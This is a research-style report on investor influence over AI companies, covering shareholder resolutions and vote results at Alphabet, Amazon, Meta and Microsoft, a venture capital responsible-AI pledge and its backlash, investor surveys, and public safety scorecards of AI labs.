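| Private engagement (Dimson and colleagues) | A specific change | Two or three contacts before success | Hostile votes, exclusion from the manager's funds, bad publicity | 18 per cent success |
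| FTSE4Good (Slager) | Meet published criteria | Regular reviews and advice | A place in the index | Companies adapted to the criteria |

The sanctions that worked were not especially severe. Being removed from an index hurts a company much less than losing its bank, but FTSE had a rule for removing companies, whereas the banks kept lending. The help mattered too, because a company may fall short from a lack of knowledge or skill as much as from unwillingness.

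However, differences in how the studies measured success could explain some of the contrast. The failures come from studies that measured pollution or lending to polluters, and the successes from studies that measured whether the company did what the investor or index wanted. Heath and colleagues might have found more influence if they had counted new policies and reports, and Dimson and colleagues might have found less if they had measured pollution. The evidence supports the claim that investors who make specific, repeated requests sometimes get what they ask for, but no study here shows that such requests lead to large improvements in outcomes.

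### How far this carries over to AI labs

There are too few leading AI labs for a test like the one by Heath and colleagues, which used 3,836 yearly company records on pollution. But the small number also makes it practical for an investor to know each lab well and keep making the same request.

Labs also have famous consumer products and depend on public trust, and engagement succeeded more often at companies with a reputation to protect. But in the same data, success was also more likely at companies that spent less on research and equipment and held more cash (CFA Institute, 2013). AI labs spend enormous sums on research and computing power, and a request for slower releases competes with that spending. Berle and colleagues, by contrast, found that fast-growing companies were more likely to satisfy the fund that had excluded them. The two results may be compatible, because a growing company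 has less to spare for a costly reform but more reason to fear losing a source of capital, unless its shares are as oversubscribed as Anthropic's were.

Founder control weakens one of the asset manager's sanctions, the hostile vote. It also makes the manager's better results on governance a poor guide to what investors could achieve at founder-controlled companies. At an ordinary company, improving governance often means giving shareholders more power, which founders have arranged their shares to avoid. Founders might agree more readily to publish test results or let outsiders examine a model, since neither threatens their control. Persuading them to delay a release would be harder, and the 13 per cent success rate on environmental and social issues is probably optimistic for such a costly request.

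Hartzmark and Shue's results apply only partly to AI labs. An insurer can't do much more for the climate, so cheap capital for insurers achieves little. But even the most careful leading lab builds systems that could cause serious harm, so it has plenty of room to improve or get worse. Rewarding careful labs may therefore do more good than rewarding clean companies does. Their warning about dirty companies seems more relevant. A careless lab that is short of money might cut its testing to bring in revenue sooner, just as a polluter under pressure puts off buying cleaner equipment. But the lab would also have less to spend on computing power and might train weaker models, so the total risk could still fall.

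Engagement may also be too slow. The asset manager typically needed a year to get a result, and a lab can release several models in that time. A request about one model would often get a result too late, so an investor would do better to ask for a rule that covers every release.

The labs' freedom to choose their investors is the hardest difference to judge. A private lab can turn away a critic who could simply buy shares in a listed company. But private investors can attach conditions to new money. The studies of funds, ratings and engagement may understate what such conditions could achieve, because they all concern listed companies, whose shares investors mostly buy from one another. The banks could have set conditions on every new loan, but there is no sign in the data that they did.

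## Shareholder votes and private engagement on AI

Shareholders in a listed company can rarely attach conditions to new investment, but they can put a request to a shareholder vote. Several large AI developers are listed or belong to listed companies. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Amazon and Meta train their own models. All three hold their annual meetings in late May or early June, and AI is now a regular subject there.

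### How a resolution reaches the ballot

A US shareholder resolution starts as a short proposal from a shareholder who has owned enough stock for long enough. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, generally requires the company to print the proposal in its proxy statement, which goes to shareholders before the annual meeting. The board adds its own view and nearly always recommends voting against the proposal. Most shareholders then vote before the meeting.

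Even a resolution that wins a majority is normally advisory, meaning the company doesn't have to comply (Raimonde 2026, *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*). An advisory vote is a much weaker form of voice than the binding vote in Broccardo and colleagues' model.

A company can exclude a shareholder proposal on several grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. Until 2025, companies usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they had a legal basis before excluding one. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving a view on almost all of these requests for the 2026 season. A company could instead declare that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff would reply that they did not object, relying solely on the company's word. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026)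 ended those replies too in August 2026.

Across the market, this made less difference than many shareholders had feared. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and colleagues report that companies do not seem to have excluded proposals at a much higher rate, partly because they worried about lawsuits. SEC chairman Paul Atkins counted only six such lawsuits, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

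Amazon is an exception. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed in five cases, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot, so any that concerned AI are missing from the voting record.

### What shareholders asked for

Average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The number of AI resolutions at the three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Zepralka and colleagues count 20 AI resolutions across all US companies that season, with median support of about 10 per cent and a high of 26 per cent.

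The requests varied widely, and so did the support for them.

| Subject | Request | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Explain how the company will meet its climate commitments as AI uses more power | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Data sourcing | Assess the risks of using outside data improperly to train and run AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Data sourcing | The same | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
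| Misinformation | Pay for an outside assessment of how to reduce false AI output | Alphabet | – | 9.3% |
| Oversight | Make the board's audit committee formally responsible for AI | Alphabet | – | 3.7% |
| Water | Report on water use in AI development | Alphabet | – | 1.5% |
| Oversight | Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon | – | 0.001% |

Investors lost less interest between 2025 and 2026 than the falling average suggests. Support for the energy resolution at Amazon fell by 1.7 percentage points, and support for the two data-sourcing resolutions barely changed, so much of the drop probably came from new requests that were less popular. The steeper fall from 2024 to 2025 came while support for environmental and social resolutions was declining generally. Raimonde reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three of the largest asset managers, have reduced their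 support for such resolutions.

AI resolutions have also done worse than most shareholder requests. The law firm Cooley calculates in its *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* that environmental and social resolutions at technology companies averaged 13 per cent support in 2026, and governance resolutions 37 per cent. Advisers' recommendations seem to matter too. Across about 3,000 US companies, social resolutions averaged 34 per cent support when the advisory firm ISS backed them and 10 per cent when it did not, though ISS may just back resolutions that investors already like.

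Support for the workers' council proposal at Amazon was so low, at 0.001 per cent, that the proposal was probably not on the form most shareholders filled in. A shareholder can sometimes raise a proposal at the meeting itself, after nearly everyone has voted. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* records one such proposal, which got 8,959 votes out of 12.8 billion. The Amazon result may therefore be weak evidence of what investors thought of a workers' council.

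The 3.7 per cent support for the board oversight proposal at Alphabet is more informative. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to tell a board how to organise itself unless the filer has identified a clear problem, and that some may have thought audit committees were already overloaded. The requests about data sourcing and misinformation received more support, but the request for a report on water use received less.

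Few of these resolutions concern the safety practices that matter most to how AI is developed. None of the ten on Alphabet's 2026 ballot proposed testing models more thoroughly before release, delaying a release or spending more on safety research. The data-sourcing resolution comes closest, because it deals with training data. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, submitted it, and it won far more support than the 2 per cent average that Cooley reports for social resolutions from opponents of ESG at technology companies.

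### How dual-class shares distort the count

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders hold almost all of the Class B shares, which make up 6.9 per cent of the company's shares but carry 58.9 per cent of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

One resolution in June 2026 asked Alphabet to give every share one vote. It received 3.85 billion of the 12.37 billion votes cast, or 31.1 per cent. To estimate what outside shareholders wanted, we can remove the insiders' votes:

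Outside support = votes in favour ÷ (all votes cast − insiders' votes)

Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes. If their holders cast all of them against the resolution, outside support was 3.85 ÷ (12.37 − 8.36), or about 96 per cent. This is the highest possible figure, because any Class B votes in favour would be included in the 3.85 billion. A more cautious estimate excludes only the votes of the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold 52.7 per cent of all votes, or about 7.47 billion. Support among everyone else was then 3.85 ÷ (12.37 − 7.47), or about 79 per cent.

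| Alphabet resolution, 2026 | Official result | Without the founders | Without any Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31% | 79% | 96% |
| AI data sourcing | 12% | 31% | 38% |
| AI misinformation | 9% | 23% | 29% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 4% | 9% | 11% |

Outside shareholders are therefore much more concerned about AI, especially training data, than the official results suggest. The founders' control decided the vote on equal voting rights, but none of the AI resolutions would have passed even without the founders' votes.

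Meta's shareholders also voted on a proposal for equal voting rights, which officially received 26.5 per cent of the vote. Founders controlled 60.8 per cent of the votes, so if they opposed it, at least two thirds of the remaining votes must have been in favour. An equal voting proposal at Alphabet received about 31 per cent in 2023, by the company's own count, and three years later its founders still had ten votes per share. Neither company has to act on such a result. If a large majority of outside owners can't get a change they have wanted for years, a 12 per cent vote on training data is unlikely to worry the board much.

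### What companies did in response

The pension plan of the United Church of Canada and other investors filed the oversight resolution at Alphabet. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the filers complained that in October 2025 the company had removed oversight of civil and human rights, added in 2020, from the charters of two board committees. They wanted the audit committee's charter to cover AI, including its risks to human rights. The board replied that all the directors already oversee AI, and that a new Risk and Compliance Committee, created that month, handles AI risks "as needed".

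*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits this resolution with influencing the company, because the new committee does some of what the filers wanted. The dates don't support this. The filers discuss the October changes in the resolution, so they must have written it after the committee existed. Earlier pressure from investors may have contributed to those changes. The new committee falls between the second and third rungs on the ladder of change, as a written policy with perhaps a little effort behind it, and it met only once in 2025. Dropping human rights from the charters was a step down. A repeat of the resolution may not reach the ballot, because a company can exclude one that recently won less than 5 per cent of the vote.

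The energy resolution at Amazon had more support but no more visible effect. As You Sow, a nonprofit that files shareholder resolutions, was among the groups behind it and similar ones at Alphabet and Meta. All three boards answered that they already disclose enough about climate. The Amazon resolution won a fifth of the votes in 2025, but the company did not publish the report it requested. When the request came back in 2026, Amazon pointed out that support had fallen. Publishing the report would reach only the first or second rung. As You Sow ultimately wants technology companies to build more clean energy, which would be a costly decision on the fourth rung.

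Microsoft is both a large AI developer and a part-owner of OpenAI. At its 2025 annual meeting, over 26 per cent of votes backed a request for a report on whether its human rights checks stop customers, including armed forces, from misusing its AI and cloud services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) gives the filers' account. Microsoft's first review failed to find that the Israeli military was misusing its services. After press reports, a second review found that the military had used Microsoft's cloud to store mass surveillance data on Palestinians. Microsoft published a summary of that review in June 2026.

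The filers object that the summary does not explain how Microsoft investigated and that the promised steps have no deadlines. They filed the resolution again, and the investors behind it now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. Shareholders will vote on it on 8 December 2026.

An investigation takes staff and money, so it reaches the third rung, while the published summary belongs on the first or second. It is hard to credit the vote with either, because the second review followed press reports and employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. The vote may have made it harder for Microsoft to withhold the findings. The case also concerns how customers use the technology, so it is weak evidence on whether shareholders could change how a lab trains or tests a model.

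Filers sometimes withdraw a resolution in return for a concession. The voting record leaves out these successes, but there can't have been many on AI. Zepralka and colleagues count 50 AI resolutions from 2024 to 2026, and on average about 90 per cent went to a vote each year, so companies excluded or filers withdrew roughly five, for whatever reason. By comparison, about 30 per cent of all shareholder proposals in 2026 did not go to a vote. The counts may miss proposals that filers dropped before anyone made them public, but a board that expects 10 per cent support has little reason to bargain.

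### Talks outside the ballot

Investors can also ask for changes in private, and some have done so together. In September 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that scores large companies on their social and environmental conduct, launched an investor coalition on ethical AI. Its 32 initial investors, who together managed $6.9 trillion, asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for using AI ethically. In about 18 months, 19 of the 44 published such principles for the first time, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025).

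The coalition probably deserves some credit, since several companies acknowledged that it had prompted them to publish or helped them do so sooner. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the launch, which gave every technology company a reason to explain its approach to AI. There was no comparison group of companies that nobody contacted, so 19 is best treated as an upper limit on what the coalition achieved with this request.

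A set of principles is also only a first-rung change, or a second-rung one if it is specific enough to count as policy. The coalition recognised this and in 2024 began asking companies to show who oversees AI, how they apply their principles, and how they assess the effects of AI on human rights. The coalition had grown by then, and it now has 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets.

Progress on these harder requests has been limited. The number of companies with a formal body for governing AI, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024. Such a body could reach the third rung if it has staff and a say over products. But the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that only 77 of 200 major technology companies had public AI principles, and only 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it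 had carried out a comprehensive human rights assessment of its AI systems. The number of companies publishing principles for the first time fell from 19 in 2024 to 9 in 2025, perhaps because the companies easiest to persuade had already published theirs.

Of 76 companies the coalition approached, 52 responded in some way. Most hardware makers, telecoms companies and software firms were open to dialogue, but the largest US cloud companies tended to avoid it. Their reluctance is a serious problem for anyone hoping to influence AI labs, because these companies train leading models themselves or supply the labs that do. The $11.3 trillion gives the investors less power over them than it might seem to, because it is the total of everything the coalition's members manage, and most of that is invested elsewhere.

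### Could private concessions explain the low votes?

People who file resolutions often argue that vote percentages are a poor measure of what a resolution achieves. Kelly Poole of As You Sow told Raimonde that a resolution lets investors signal concern and educate others about a risk, and that this can lead to change on its own. Votes are also a biased measure of engagement, because a filer who gets a good offer in private has no need for a vote. The resolutions that reach the ballot are therefore mostly those for which talks failed or never took place.

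Shareholder campaigns have changed companies on issues other than AI. Raimonde reports that they prompted FedEx to review its executive severance policies and helped persuade Netflix to make directors stand for election every year. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie 2026) cites the spread of proxy access, which lets shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot, from six companies to about 800. McRitchie campaigns for shareholder rights and chose a favourable example, but the increase is too large to dismiss. These changes were all in governance, where Dimson and colleagues also found that engagement worked best.

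Several facts suggest that private engagement on AI has not had many hidden successes. Nearly all the resolutions went to a vote, and shareholders filed some of them again the following year with the same request. The biggest cloud companies avoided the coalition's investors. Those investors have good reason to publicize what they achieve, since stewardship helps them attract clients, yet the achievement they publicize most is a set of published principles. If labs often agreed quietly to requests such as testing a model for longer, at least one investor would probably have mentioned it, though this evidence would not reveal an occasional case.

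Large investors have also become more cautious about what they ask for in private. An investor that owns more than 5 per cent of a company can file a short disclosure form if it is passive, but must file a longer one if it seeks to influence control. In February 2025 the SEC's staff changed their guidance, casting doubt on whether an investor who presses management for changes still counts as passive. Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive institutions changed how they engage as a result. These are the shareholders whose private requests a board would be most likely to take seriously.

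Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold banks and large polluters to their net zero pledges, announced in May 2026 that it was closing. It had concluded that investor pressure "only works at the margins" without broader action by lawmakers and regulators.

Investors may soon lose another source of pressure in private talks, the threat of a public vote. In September 2026 the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposed to abolish the rule that requires companies to include qualifying shareholder resolutions in their proxy statements. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds its legal authority, and that state law and companies' governing documents should decide the matter. McRitchie expects that a final decision could come before the 2027 season. The SEC estimates that abolition would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or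 $49,000 per proposal, but McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits.

Some companies may voluntarily keep letting shareholders file proposals. Microsoft has agreed to preserve that right through 2027 (Holloway 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). At other companies, shareholders might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting, but most shareholders would already have voted. Under the SEC's plan, managers could also cast those shareholders' votes against the proposal unless they had opted out.

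## Venture capital pledges and surveys of venture investors

Unlike most shareholders in a listed company, venture capital funds can make requests during due diligence, the checks an investor makes on a company before a deal. For example, a fund could ask how a start-up tests its AI, and refuse to invest or add a condition to the contract if it disliked the answer. In November 2023, a group of funds publicly promised to do something similar, though in much weaker terms.

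### A pledge to make "reasonable efforts"

Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit coalition of investors and technology executives, launched the voluntary pledge in San Francisco alongside Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary. Hemant Taneja, chief executive of the venture firm General Catalyst, co-founded RIL. Axios counted 35 investors at the launch, including General Catalyst, Lux Capital, Bain Capital and Mayfield. By early 2024, over 100 venture funds and others in the technology industry had signed, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

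Start-ups that sign make five commitments: to secure support for responsible AI throughout the organisation, to be transparent, to forecast the risks and benefits of their AI, to audit and test products for safety, and to keep improving. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) quotes the investors' weaker promises, which are to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage their companies to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments during due diligence, and to foster responsible practices. An investor could keep all three promises by sending each company a link to the commitments and rereading them before each deal. The promises don't require an investor to turn down a careless start-up or report on its own actions, and there is no penalty for doing nothing.

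Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) seems to have planned something stricter. Before the launch, its *Overview* described the future protocol as an "accountability mechanism" for start-ups and investors. In October 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that signatories would disclose safety evaluations, submit to regular audits of their AI and carry out any improvements. That report may have conflated the commitments planned for start-ups with those planned for investors, so it is hard to say how much RIL dropped.

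The Commerce Department had a small role. It told RIL about its priorities, and a senior official described voluntary commitments as a possible "bridge to regulation" in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*. Some of the investors apparently hoped the commitments would prevent regulation, because Axios also reported that the effort was partly about protecting their returns from it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the project and contributed to the protocol, and an Anthropic policy analyst sat on the working group. The labs had useful expertise but also an interest in how demanding investors would become.

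### The backlash

Many founders disliked the pledge. PYMNTS (2023) reported that some people in the field cancelled meetings with venture firms over it, and one chief executive thanked the signatories for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". Critics feared that such statements would endanger open-source research and lead to rules that favour large companies. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that nobody can ensure the safety of a general-purpose model and that trying to do so is likely to make it less safe. Others doubted that venture investors were qualified to audit AI models, and the newsletter Ben's Bites complained about vague definitions. Taneja replied the next day, stressing the value of open source and promising that government would hear from founders at every stage as well as from well-resourced companies.

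Some investors were hostile too. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, had recently published a manifesto that named "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemies of technology. The Information's profile of Taneja described "a loud chorus of jeers from his VC peers".

The backlash gave investors more to lose by signing, but it didn't make the pledge a better signal of how careful an investor is, because a founder who boycotts every signatory punishes careful and careless investors equally. It also shows how easily a start-up could avoid questions about safety by raising money from one of the many large funds that had not signed.

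In a statement to the US Senate, Teresa Carlson cited General Catalyst's signature to support the claim that the firm had "taken a leading role" in policy discussions among technology investors.

### What happened after the launch

In its tax filing for 2022, reproduced by Impala's *Responsible Innovation Labs Inc*, RIL stated that it was focusing on implementing the commitments. The filing lists about $497,000 for RIL's programme. If RIL had spent a similar sum entirely on checking 100 signatories, it would have had about $5,000 for each, enough for only a limited audit.

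There is little sign that Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) checked on the signatories. Its newsletter carried weekly news about AI until March 2024, then published only four posts by the end of August 2025. Two were about elections, and none reported on the signatories. The Startups and Society Initiative, another group that made tools for founders, has since joined forces with RIL and describes RIL's work as coaching, practical frameworks and community. This could help founders who already want to be careful, but it puts no pressure on an investor who signed and did nothing. Even the Principles for Responsible Investment, which have been lightly enforced, require signatories to report every year.

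No outside body appears to have checked the signatories as a group either. The closest check is a scorecard from human rights campaigners, which happened to include two signatories.

### Twelve firms and no replies

Amnesty International USA and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' effects on human rights, studied the ten largest venture funds that had invested in generative AI. They also studied two start-up accelerators, Techstars and Y Combinator, which give young companies training as well as money. All 12 were American.

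In May 2023 the campaigners wrote to each firm to ask whether it had ever turned down a deal or sold a stake because of human rights risks, whether its term sheets (which set out the main conditions of an investment) required respect for human rights, and what happened to companies that broke those terms. The firms had about ten days to answer. None did, and none replied to a second letter in November that set out the findings.

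None of the firms responded, so the campaigners scored them on public documents alone. They used eight indicators worth up to two points each, covering public commitments, formal policies, due diligence and support for companies after investing. Nine of the 12 firms scored zero. Techstars scored 12 out of 16, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6.

Amnesty International acknowledges that firms may have practices they don't publish, but its press release, *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence*, accuses leading firms of having "refused to implement" basic checks. It also refers to "surveys" without mentioning that nobody answered them. A score of zero shows only that the campaigners found nothing in public. The scoring also reflects what they campaign for. Four of the eight indicators concern human rights by name, so a fund that insisted on rigorous safety tests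 but never used the phrase "human rights" could lose half the points.

Insight Partners and General Catalyst both signed the RIL pledge in November 2023, a month before the scorecard came out, so the scores could hardly show its effects. Insight has had an ESG policy since 2015 and pays an outside adviser to assess ESG risks in every new investment. Most of its points therefore reflect things it did before signing, which is selection rather than influence. General Catalyst got one of its six points for signing the pledge and another for working with RIL on support for its companies. Because the scorecard gives credit for signing, its scores can't be used to test whether signing changed a firm's practices.

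RIL's tax filing lists Bessemer Venture Partners among the investors who had joined in support of RIL's charter or one of its commitments, but the campaigners searched Bessemer's website, found no relevant information and gave it a score of zero. Either supporting RIL had changed little at Bessemer, or searching its website was a poor way to find out what had changed.

Techstars has a stricter policy. It screens applicants against a list of excluded activities and won't fund start-ups that engage in them. It also questions investors and corporate partners who want to work with it, and turns away those who give unsatisfactory answers unless they present a plan to improve. These rules are clear and carry consequences, but the description comes from Techstars itself, and the campaigners did not verify that it had ever turned anyone away.

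### What venture investors say about themselves

A later survey got answers, but from a more sympathetic group. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) presents the results for the Project Liberty Institute, which promotes responsible technology. Reframe Venture, which works on responsible investing in venture capital, ran the survey with the institute and ImpactVC between September 2025 and February 2026. It covered 56 venture investors, and the researchers also interviewed 30 venture investors and limited partners (the organisations whose money venture funds invest).

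Of the 56 respondents, 73 per cent believed that companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. Over 90 per cent saw major investment opportunities in products that make AI more trustworthy, such as tools for checking and governing AI systems. But only 14 per cent rated their firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence, according to UK Private Capital (2026). Lowenstein Sandler suggested in 2024 that the RIL commitments could reshape due diligence for AI start-ups, with signatories looking for risk forecasts and detailed testing plans. The survey did not single out RIL signatories, but its results show no sign of a change that large across the industry.

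These figures come from a small, self-selected sample. Reframe Venture (2025) recruited for its anonymous survey through an open call in its newsletter. At the time of the call, it had 50 responses and wanted 100. Because anyone could answer, there is no meaningful response rate. The 73 per cent is about 41 of 56 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Readers of a newsletter on responsible venture capital probably care more about the subject than most investors do, so support among investors in general is likely to be lower.

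This bias makes the low figure for due diligence more striking, since even in a sympathetic group most had not yet done it. But the organisers also had an interest in showing that investors lack the skills to assess AI risks, because that finding helps make the case for the due diligence toolkit for venture investors that they released in December 2025. Fehlinger calls the toolkit the first practical framework specifically for venture capital investment, although RIL had published a guide for start-ups and their investors two years earlier. The claim suggests that RIL's guide was not very widely used, but it is weak evidence because people often call their own products the first.

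Limited partners could put pressure on venture funds, just as funds could on start-ups. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, reports that 75 per cent of limited partners surveyed in an earlier study saw the harms of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. To put pressure on funds, they would have to refuse to invest in those that ignore this risk.

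### A framework built with investors

Other researchers have tried to give investors better questions. The Australian research agency CSIRO and the fund manager Alphinity developed a method for assessing how companies use AI, which Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating ESG and AI*, describe. It has three parts:

| Part | What the investor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI use cases | Looks at 27 common uses of AI, three in each of nine industries | How much each use matters |
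| Governance indicators | Checks ten signs of commitment, such as the board's knowledge of AI and a public policy | A governance score |
| Deep dive | Works through 42 questions based on eight ethical principles | A grade: unacceptable, weak, moderate or strong |

In the first part, the investor counts how many of nine environmental and social topics a use of AI affects. Up to three topics is a low impact, four to seven is medium, and eight or nine is high. Benefits and harms count alike, so a use that helps with eight topics gets the same impact level as one that harms all eight. The investor then combines this level with the likely legal risk and the scope of the impact to show where AI matters most, which may not be where it is most dangerous.

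The team based the framework partly on interviews with 28 of the more than 100 companies it invited, according to *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (Perera, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Companies that declined often said their responsible AI practices were immature, so the practices of the 28 were probably better than average. Most of the 28 were users of AI rather than labs, including banks, mining companies and a toll-road operator.

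About 40 per cent of the 28 companies (roughly 11) had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10 per cent (roughly three) had published one. A search of public documents would have missed most of these policies, which is a reason to doubt some of the zeros on the campaigners' scorecard. Private conversations clearly can reveal policies that companies don't put on their websites, though venture firms may not follow the same pattern.

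There is no evidence yet that the framework has changed any company. Alphinity's investors tested successive versions for nearly five months, but they were part of the team and were checking whether it suited their work. Lee and colleagues report positive feedback from the investment community since the release in April 2024, but they do not report any company that improved after an investor used the framework. Alphinity could test for this effect by scoring 40 companies, choosing 20 at random for follow-up meetings about their weak points, and having someone outside the team score all 40 again a year later.

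### What self-reports can and can't show

Surveys can be good evidence of intent and effort if people answer honestly, which anonymity makes more likely. How much they reveal also depends on the question.

| Question to a venture investor | What an honest "yes" shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do you think responsible AI matters? | Intent | Whether the fund does anything about it |
| Do you cover it in due diligence? | Effort | Whether the answers ever affect a decision |
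| Have you turned down a deal because of it? | Willingness to give up a possible profit | Whether the start-up improved or found another investor |
| Do your contracts require it, and have you enforced them? | Leverage, and willingness to use it | Whether the start-up would have done the same anyway |

The headline results of the 2026 survey answer the first two questions. The campaigners asked versions of the last two, and got no replies.

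Even full answers could not establish influence, since investors may sincerely take credit for a safety test that the founders had already planned.

Venture funds also have little influence over most decisions about how AI is developed. They don't usually control the companies they invest in, and most of those companies don't train leading models. Taneja told Axios that start-ups would all be using models that are "effectively black boxes". If every signatory kept the pledge, start-ups might choose and test those models more carefully, but the labs would still decide how to train them. A few signatories have closer ties to a lab. SoftBank Investment Advisers, for example, belongs to the SoftBank group, a large investor in OpenAI. Whatever the size of the investment, though, the pledge requires only reasonable efforts, and a paragraph in an internal memo would probably meet that requirement.

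Founders would be a better source of evidence than investors. Researchers could ask start-ups backed by signatories, and similar start-ups backed by other funds, which safety questions each investor raised before the deal and what the start-up changed as a result. They could then check the answers against term sheets and emails, and compare deals made before and after November 2023.

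## Public scorecards of AI companies' safety promises

Outsiders rarely see term sheets and emails, so they mostly judge AI companies by what the companies publish. Two detailed scorecards do this. One checks whether companies kept their promises to the White House, and the other grades how responsibly the leading labs behave in general.

### Eight promises and 30 indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers 16 companies, because Apple joined the original 15 in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company earned a point if its public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 per cent). Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent.

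| Commitment | What it asks for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Ways to identify AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Published capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Work on AI safety, privacy and protecting children | 55% |
| Information sharing | Exchanges about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming | Tests in which people try to make a model misbehave | 35% |
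| Society's greatest challenges | Support for AI work on problems such as climate change | 35% |
| Reports by outsiders | Rewards for people who find weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Protection of the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to copy it | 23% |

The high score for watermarking is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent. The promise to report publicly is also easier to keep than most of the others. For example, all 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. On the 19 indicators outside these two commitments, the average was only about 41 per cent.

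The lowest average score, for protecting model weights, is 23 per cent if the software company Palantir gets full marks, as in the paper's detailed results, but 17 per cent if it gets zero, as in the summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for this commitment.

As with the venture capital scorecard, scores based on public documents may be too low. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a lab may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its weights.

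The scores may also be too high. The researchers relied on companies' own statements and left out leaks and news reports. They also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Vague wording made such judgements difficult. Two researchers scored every company separately and initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores.

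Even perfectly accurate scores wouldn't show that the promises changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the gap would reflect which companies signed early rather than an effect of signing. Applying the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 would help to check this.

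### Grades from seven experts

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. A panel of seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

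The panel used news reports and test results as well as company documents, so it could compare a company's conduct with its promises. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

The scores below use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

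| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
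| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

All nine companies did worst on "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in this area, a D+.

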